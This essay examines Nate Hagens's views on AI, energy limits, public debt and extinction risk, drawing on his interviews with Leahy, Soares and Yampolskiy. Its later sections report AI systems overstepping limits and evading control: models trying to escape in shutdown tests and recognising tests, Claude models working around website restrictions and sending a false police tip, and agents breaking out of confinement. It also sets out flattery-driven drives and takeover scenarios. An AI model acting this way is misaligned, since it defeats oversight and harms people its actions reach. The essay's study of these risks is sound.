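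Schmachtenberger would lock in the savings by law, for example by requiring a megawatt of fossil capacity to close for every new megawatt of renewables. Hagens replied that this would not work unless people also wanted to use less. The European Union has tried something similar by capping total emissions from its power stations and heavy industry, so an efficiency gain in one factory cannot push the total above the cap. According to the European Commission, those emissions were about half their 2005 level in 2024. Europeans did not have to stop wanting economic growth first, though most of the world's emissions have no such cap.

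### A country with a metabolism

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compared very powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre and asked how humanity could survive its arrival. Hagens (2026) replied in February with *A Country of Geniuses*. He found the comparison useful but thought Amodei had left out most of the physical world. The reply also discusses institutions and the way developers "grow" AI systems, but its points about physical needs, goals and debt are most relevant to whether AI speeds up the economy.

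Hagens writes that a country has a metabolism, and that Amodei says almost nothing about energy, water, materials or ecological limits. Data centres need chips, copper, concrete, cooling and transmission lines, and in some parts of the United States they already outbid other users for power. Hagens expects permits, grid capacity, water shortages and political conflict to slow construction. He cites silver at more than $100 an ounce as a sign of scarcity, a price he says makes silver 40% of the cost of a solar panel. That is a problem for solar power, but it is little evidence of how much material AI needs.

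Globally, data centres use much less energy than Hagens's emphasis suggests. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. That averages 47 gigawatts, about 0.25% of the 19 terawatts at which Hagens says the world economy runs. Even if all the electricity came from power stations that wasted 60% of their fuel's energy, the share would be about 0.6%. Schmachtenberger's claim that data centres used more energy than Italy can be true only of electricity, because Italy also burns a lot of oil and gas.

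The 2020 paper also gave far too high a figure for the share of the world's electricity used by computers, phones, servers and networks, at over 15%. Hagens cites a 2015 paper by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, who projected electricity use to 2030 under several scenarios. In *ICT sector electricity consumption and greenhouse gas emissions* (2024), Jens Malmodin, Nina Lövehagen and colleagues put the share at about 4% in 2020.

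The evidence for Hagens's claim about the trend is stronger. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, Eric Masanet, Arman Shehabi and colleagues (2020) found that the computing done in data centres rose by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%. Since then, efficiency has not improved fast enough to offset the growth in computing. The International Energy Agency reported that data centres' electricity use grew by about 12% a year in the five years to 2024, and projected that it would reach 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3% of world electricity. The share can be much larger in individual countries. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office.

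Hagens's case therefore rests mainly on AI's indirect effects. By his rule of thumb, each 1% of GDP growth takes about 0.7% more energy. If AI raised world growth by one percentage point for one year, energy demand would rise by an extra 0.7%, or about 130 gigawatts. That is more than all data centres used in 2024, even counting the fuel wasted in generating their power. The extra demand would build up every year that the faster growth lasted.

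### What is the growth for?

Hagens thinks people argue too much about what AI can do and too little about what they want from it. He quotes Dennis Meadows, a co-author of the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, who told him that tools "just amplify the priorities of whoever holds the tool". If those priorities are growth and power, a better tool will bring the world to its ecological limits sooner.

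Meadows's remark is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody steers the economy. It implies that who holds the tool matters, so a grid operator could use AI to cut waste while an oil company used it to drill. Hagens could reply that competition gives most holders much the same priorities. That is plausible for listed companies, but less so for a public health service or a conservation group. The remark also assumes that the tool has no priorities of its own.

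Amodei looks forward to economic growth of 10 to 20% a year, and Hagens asks whether that is physically possible. In the spoken version of his essay, Hagens says energy use would double every five to ten years, even with efficiency gains. This fits his rule of thumb, under which energy use would grow by 7 to 14% a year. By his account, world oil production grew by 6 or 7% a year in the 1960s, so the lower rate has a precedent, at least for one fuel. Sustaining 14% would mean using nearly four times as much energy after a decade, which is very hard to imagine. Economic growth as fast as Amodei's would probably have to come from activities that use much less energy per dollar than today's economy does. If it could not, the limits Hagens describes would also restrict how much AI could speed up the superorganism.

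### A bet on outgrowing the debt

Hagens suggests that governments may no longer have a choice about AI, though he calls this his most speculative point. He argues that the United States and other indebted powers cannot stabilize their finances through spending cuts, monetary policy or reform, so they are betting that AI will raise productivity and tax revenue before investors lose confidence in their debt. If the bet succeeds, it postpones the Great Simplification, but if it fails, governments will be unable to keep their promises.

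The arithmetic makes such a bet look reasonable. The US federal government's debt is roughly equal to a year's GDP, and its annual deficit is roughly 6% of GDP. At those levels, GDP has to grow by about 6.4% a year, including inflation, to keep the debt from rising relative to it. With 2% inflation and 2% ordinary growth, AI would need to add about 2.4 percentage points. That would more than double ordinary growth, but it is far less than Amodei hopes for.

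Hagens's claim that "nothing else is left" is harder to believe. Governments in the United States collect about a quarter of GDP in taxes, compared with about a third in the average rich country, so they could raise taxes if voters would accept it. They also have other reasons to support AI. Amodei observes that the opportunities AI offers now drive many political decisions, and Hagens himself mentions competition with China.

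The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 showed how such a bet could go wrong. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. They also feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction, the sort of political obstacle Hagens had predicted in February.

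Share prices can fall while a technology keeps improving, as they did after the internet boom of the 1990s, so the sell-off does not show that AI will fail to raise growth. But a government that needs the growth soon could still lose its bet. Lower share prices reduce capital gains tax revenue and make it more expensive for companies to raise money for new data centres, which would delay both the growth and the extra energy use that Hagens expects to come with it.

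## Is AI only a tool, or could it act on its own?

Hagens's argument about extraction assumes that AI does roughly what its owners want, and that the problem is what they want. For years he had little reason to question this. In the 2020 paper he allowed that a superorganism could in principle be superintelligent, but he thought ours was not. When Schmachtenberger returned to the podcast The Great Simplification (2024), Hagens said in his introduction that energy and other limits would probably arrive before the AI future his guest described, but that he deferred to Schmachtenberger on the subject.

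### How his view changed

The first sign of a change came in a February 2025 talk based on notes from a flight. Hagens (2025) said he had underestimated "the AI pulse" and how soon society might lose the governance it needed. He asked whether AI and small groups of people might carry out a "hostile takeover" of the superorganism, though he thought real-world supply chains and ordinary human incompetence might prevent it.

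Three months later he sounded more sceptical. In a talk he recorded on 20 May 2025, Hagens said that if he was an expert in anything, it was in why artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can) and superintelligence were "unlikely to actually happen". He expected a currency, bond or geopolitical crisis to come first, but said he didn't know. Most of the talk was about psychology, and in it he sorted people into eight types, from the "meek", who have no access to AI, to the "dissolved", who might talk to chatbots for ten or fifteen hours a day. He concluded that AI was "not just a tool" and could be a sorting mechanism. He meant that AI would change the people who used it, as television also did, not that it would have aims of its own.

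The next day Hagens interviewed Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. In November he interviewed Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both told him that AI could cause human extinction. Hagens told Soares that he had come late to AI and saw technology as a straw for reaching natural resources.

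In January 2026, Hagens's views still had traces of the idea that AI is a tool. In The Great Simplification's *The Creature in the Machine* (2026), he said people could make technology serve care or use it to build a society around competition, though he was talking about technology in general and mentioned AI only in passing. Ten days after that talk came out, in his reply to Amodei, he said the story that AI is a tool and humans choose the ends was perhaps a "fairytale". He preferred Soares and Yudkowsky's phrase that AI systems are "grown, not built", which he said he hadn't really understood until he read their work.

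On 1 September 2026, Hagens spoke on The Great Simplification to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has worked on AI safety for well over a decade. In his introduction, Hagens said he increasingly saw AI as "a primary hurdle for more benign human futures", though he still considered it one part of a larger problem. He told Yampolskiy that he liked using AI within limits but wished nobody had invented it.

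### What "grown, not built" means

Programmers write ordinary software line by line. To make a language model, they write a program that adjusts a huge set of numbers. The model reads the start of a text and guesses the next word, and the program nudges each number in the direction that would have made the right word more likely. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Soares compared the process to tuning a trillion dials a trillion times, after which the computer talks and "no one really knows why". The developers choose the training task but don't write the habits the model develops to do it.

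Soares argued on The Great Simplification (2025) that training a mind for a target tends to give it drives for things that accompany the target. His main example is evolution, which in effect trained humans to pass on their genes. Humans ended up wanting sex, food and affection, and later invented contraception, which lets them have sex without passing on their genes.

Hagens recognized the argument at once because his theory starts with people pursuing the feelings that accompanied their ancestors' success. A model trained to be helpful might similarly develop a drive for something that usually accompanied helpfulness, such as approval. Leahy gave two possible cases on The Great Simplification (2025). He had heard that ChatGPT stopped answering in Croatian because Croatian users kept voting its answers down. When an update made ChatGPT more flattering, he received about ten times as many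 emails from people whose grand theories it had endorsed.

Soares's argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on much more than flattery. The system must be better than every human at every mental task, including building better AI. Its drives must differ from what people want, and most drives must be easier to satisfy in a world rebuilt to serve them. Humans can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so they would probably die as a side effect of the rebuilding, as ants do when people build a skyscraper.

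The comparison with evolution is the weakest part of the argument, and Soares says it needs care. Developers can test a model, notice bad behavior and retrain it, which evolution could not do on purpose. Human drives also stayed close enough to reproduction to produce eight billion people. But the gap between those drives and reproduction widened when humans became clever enough to get what they wanted without having children, which supports Soares's worry about more capable systems. He also thinks developers who failed with a superintelligence would not get a second try.

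Yampolskiy goes further and thinks control is impossible. He compares a safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would have to run forever without one serious mistake, even while improving itself or under attack from hackers. When Hagens noted that Yampolskiy puts the chance of extinction above 99%, Yampolskiy replied that he gives that figure simply because it is impossible to build a superintelligence that people could control. But well-tested laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, and nobody has established a comparable law about AI. The lack of a perfect guarantee also doesn't make disaster nearly certain. Leahy guessed that there was a 50 to 80% chance that humans would be largely or entirely extinct within 50 years if nobody did anything. Both men's figures are estimates based on personal judgement.

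### A brain for the superorganism

Amodei reported that AI already did most of the coding at Anthropic and could speed up the development of its own successors. Hagens described this as the superorganism "building its own cognitive layer" to join its fossil-powered muscles. Less than a year earlier, in the Leahy interview, he had called algorithms the superorganism's beating heart.

The new image changes his theory more than he acknowledges. The superorganism of the 2020 paper was mindless, which will no longer be true if AI systems take over the planning. Leahy described how this could happen without the AI systems rebelling. A company finds that an AI makes a better chief executive than its current one, and appoints it. Hedge funds and politicians start relying on AI in the same way, and their rivals have to follow.

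If AI systems pursue profit as instructed, they act as the economy's brain, and all of Hagens's worries about extraction apply with more force. If they pursue goals that nobody gave them, the economy could end up serving something other than profit or people. The phrase "cognitive layer" suits the first case, while "hostile takeover", from February 2025, could describe the second. Hagens has not clearly chosen between them. He told Yampolskiy that AI looked like a software upgrade bolted on to a "psychopathic economic system", which still puts most of the blame on the economy.

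### Would better institutions be enough?

Developers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue what they or society intend. Hagens accepts that this matters, but calls institutions "the real alignment layer". He argues that most harm in modern societies comes from bad incentives, captured regulators and companies that leave others to pay their costs. So he asks who deploys AI, under what liability rules and audits, and who suffers when it fails. His example is social media, which intensified political polarization although nobody designed it to.

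Leahy agreed with much of this. He thought social media companies, like oil companies, were profitable only because they did not pay for the damage they caused. Hagens said a chief executive who put the biosphere ahead of profit would soon lose the job. Leahy replied that this process, rather than humanity, was building superintelligence, so he did not expect the result to be kind. The two positions are compatible here, because competition pushes companies to build systems faster than anyone learns to understand them.

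They disagree about what good institutions could achieve. Soares told Hagens that people must be trying to do good, know which actions would have good results, and be able to make an AI that takes those actions. Courts and regulators can improve motives and judgement, but they can't supply a technical method that nobody has discovered. Soares compares today's developers to medieval alchemists trying to turn lead into gold. In his view, an honest and well-regulated company could still build something that killed everyone.

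But a regulator can forbid a superintelligence without knowing how to control one. Soares wants a global halt and Yampolskiy a permanent ban, and both would depend on governments. So Hagens is right that governance is central, but the reforms he lists, such as audits and liability, would mostly govern how companies use AI. They would not necessarily stop anyone from building a system no one could control.

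Hagens suggested that the race to build superintelligence was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. A company head who expects a rival to build it anyway gains little safety by quitting and gives up the rewards. Soares agreed that company heads face this problem, but thought world leaders could stop the race and did not yet understand the danger.

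Yampolskiy added that any government, American or Chinese, that built a superintelligence would lose power to it. If both governments believed this, neither would want to race once the other had stopped, and the remaining problem would be to verify that both had stopped. Hagens worried that Americans might accept the danger while China did not. Soares said he had never proposed that one country stop alone.

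Leahy agreed with Hagens that nobody was in charge of the world, but he had less sympathy for the companies. When Hagens suggested that AI executives who quit would be leaving the race to others, Leahy called this a "fake answer". He argued that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was rich and well connected enough to lobby for a slowdown, or could at least stop making things worse. Leahy thought the leaders of the field wanted status and power, and had wanted to build superintelligence for at least a decade. If he is right, competition explains why the race is hard to leave, but particular people's ambitions helped to start it, which fits poorly with a theory in which replacing the people at the top changes very little.

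### What happened by the end of 2026

Hagens's May 2025 forecast looks much weaker now than when he made it. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, largely on software tasks. It was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth per year.

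That still falls short of AGI as Leahy defines it. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A system that could do anything a person can do on a computer would score much higher. Hagens set no date, so a financial or political crisis could still come before AGI, but at this pace the crisis would have to come fairly soon.

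Evidence against the tool view from the same year was better than what Soares had when he spoke to Hagens. He described artificial tests in which researchers gave a model false information that they were about to shut it down and watched whether it tried to escape. Some newer models had begun to recognize such tests, which made good behaviour harder to interpret.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one model sent false information to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called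 the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal tests.

Soares defines intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. His example is a shopper who wants milk, finds the road closed and takes another route. Claude did something similar when it got round a restriction, which an engine or a microscope cannot do. This shows that a system can follow an instruction in a way its developers tried to prevent. Claude may have had no lasting goal of its own, just as the shopper may be buying the milk for someone else.

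The other case, which Hagens raised with Yampolskiy, involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Yampolskiy said thousands of agents had worked together for four months to break out of confinement, and compared them to ants that sacrifice themselves for the colony. The writer Venkatesh Rao described a dispute over what had happened. Some commentators saw hundreds of agents forming a primitive society, while security sceptics saw an ordinary failure in which people had given poorly isolated software too many privileges and left login details exposed. Investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine.

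Both accounts could be partly true. Careless security explains how the agents got out, but not why they used the opening. Coordination among copies of one model is weak evidence of a society, because copies with the same training and task are likely to behave alike. The incident supports Leahy and Soares's view that these systems are unpredictable, and Hagens's view that companies deploy them carelessly.

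### Could energy limits arrive in time?

Hagens had spent twenty years warning about limits on energy, metals, water and money. He put his old expectation to Yampolskiy as a possible "optimistic angle". A shortage of any of these might bring on an AI winter, a period when funding and progress dry up, and give safety researchers more time.

Yampolskiy thought AI was too close to human level, and becoming efficient too quickly, for shortages to delay it by decades. Leahy believed that the grid already had enough electricity to build AGI, and that the world already had a hundred times the computing power needed. He gave no calculation and said he was no expert on energy. But since data centres use such a small share of the world's electricity, a government that cared enough about AI could keep them running through a fairly severe shortage.

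A financial crisis is more likely to slow AI, because it could halt the construction of new data centres, though the existing models, chips and methods would remain. Hagens argues that indebted governments see AI as their last way out. If so, they would have a strong reason to pay for it in a crisis.

Physical limits matter more to what a superintelligence could do once built. Leahy said a system as capable as the best scientist, running a thousand times faster, could do two years of research in a day. Hagens objected that scientists still have to go out and measure plankton. Leahy accepted this for some fields but pointed out that AI research happens in software. But AI researchers still have to run experiments on chips, so faster thinking alone would not speed up their work a thousandfold. Hagens also noted that an AI would need people to supply its energy. Leahy answered that this would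 be true "for a while", and he thought humans would lose control well before they died out.

### Treaties, restraint and another kind of wealth

Hagens wants governments to pursue "real treaty-level coordination" on AI, which he considers almost as dangerous as nuclear war. He credits Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, and others with making the case for binding agreements. Harris, a guest on The Great Simplification (2026) in March, said that seeing the risks clearly should lead people to ask what they want to steer towards instead.

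AI's energy use could make such a treaty easier to enforce. Soares said that the largest training runs need data centres that are visible from space and use as much electricity as a city, so inspectors would know where to look. But if Leahy is right about existing computing power, a treaty would have to cover chips that companies already own as well as new construction.

The United States and China set up talks on AI in September, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reported that after meeting President Xi in November, President Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Neither government has accepted anything like Yampolskiy's ban.

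Hagens's other remedies are less definite. He borrows Schmachtenberger's idea that every tradition's definition of wisdom includes restraint. He would judge progress by the kind of richness people want, within ecological, psychological and institutional limits, rather than by whether AI raises GDP. He does not say how to measure this or who would enforce the limits. He also asks what might slow deployment, but leaves the question open.

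Hagens's most practical suggestion is what he calls Goldilocks technology, which would help civilization without demanding more energy or social change than it can bear. Yampolskiy offered the example of an AI that only predicts how proteins fold, under a human scientist's direction. Both men like this example, but for different reasons. An equally narrow AI that finds oil would satisfy Yampolskiy because a person would stay in control of it, but Hagens would see it as a way to extract oil faster. Even a perfectly enforced ban on superintelligence would leave companies free to build the oil-finding AI.
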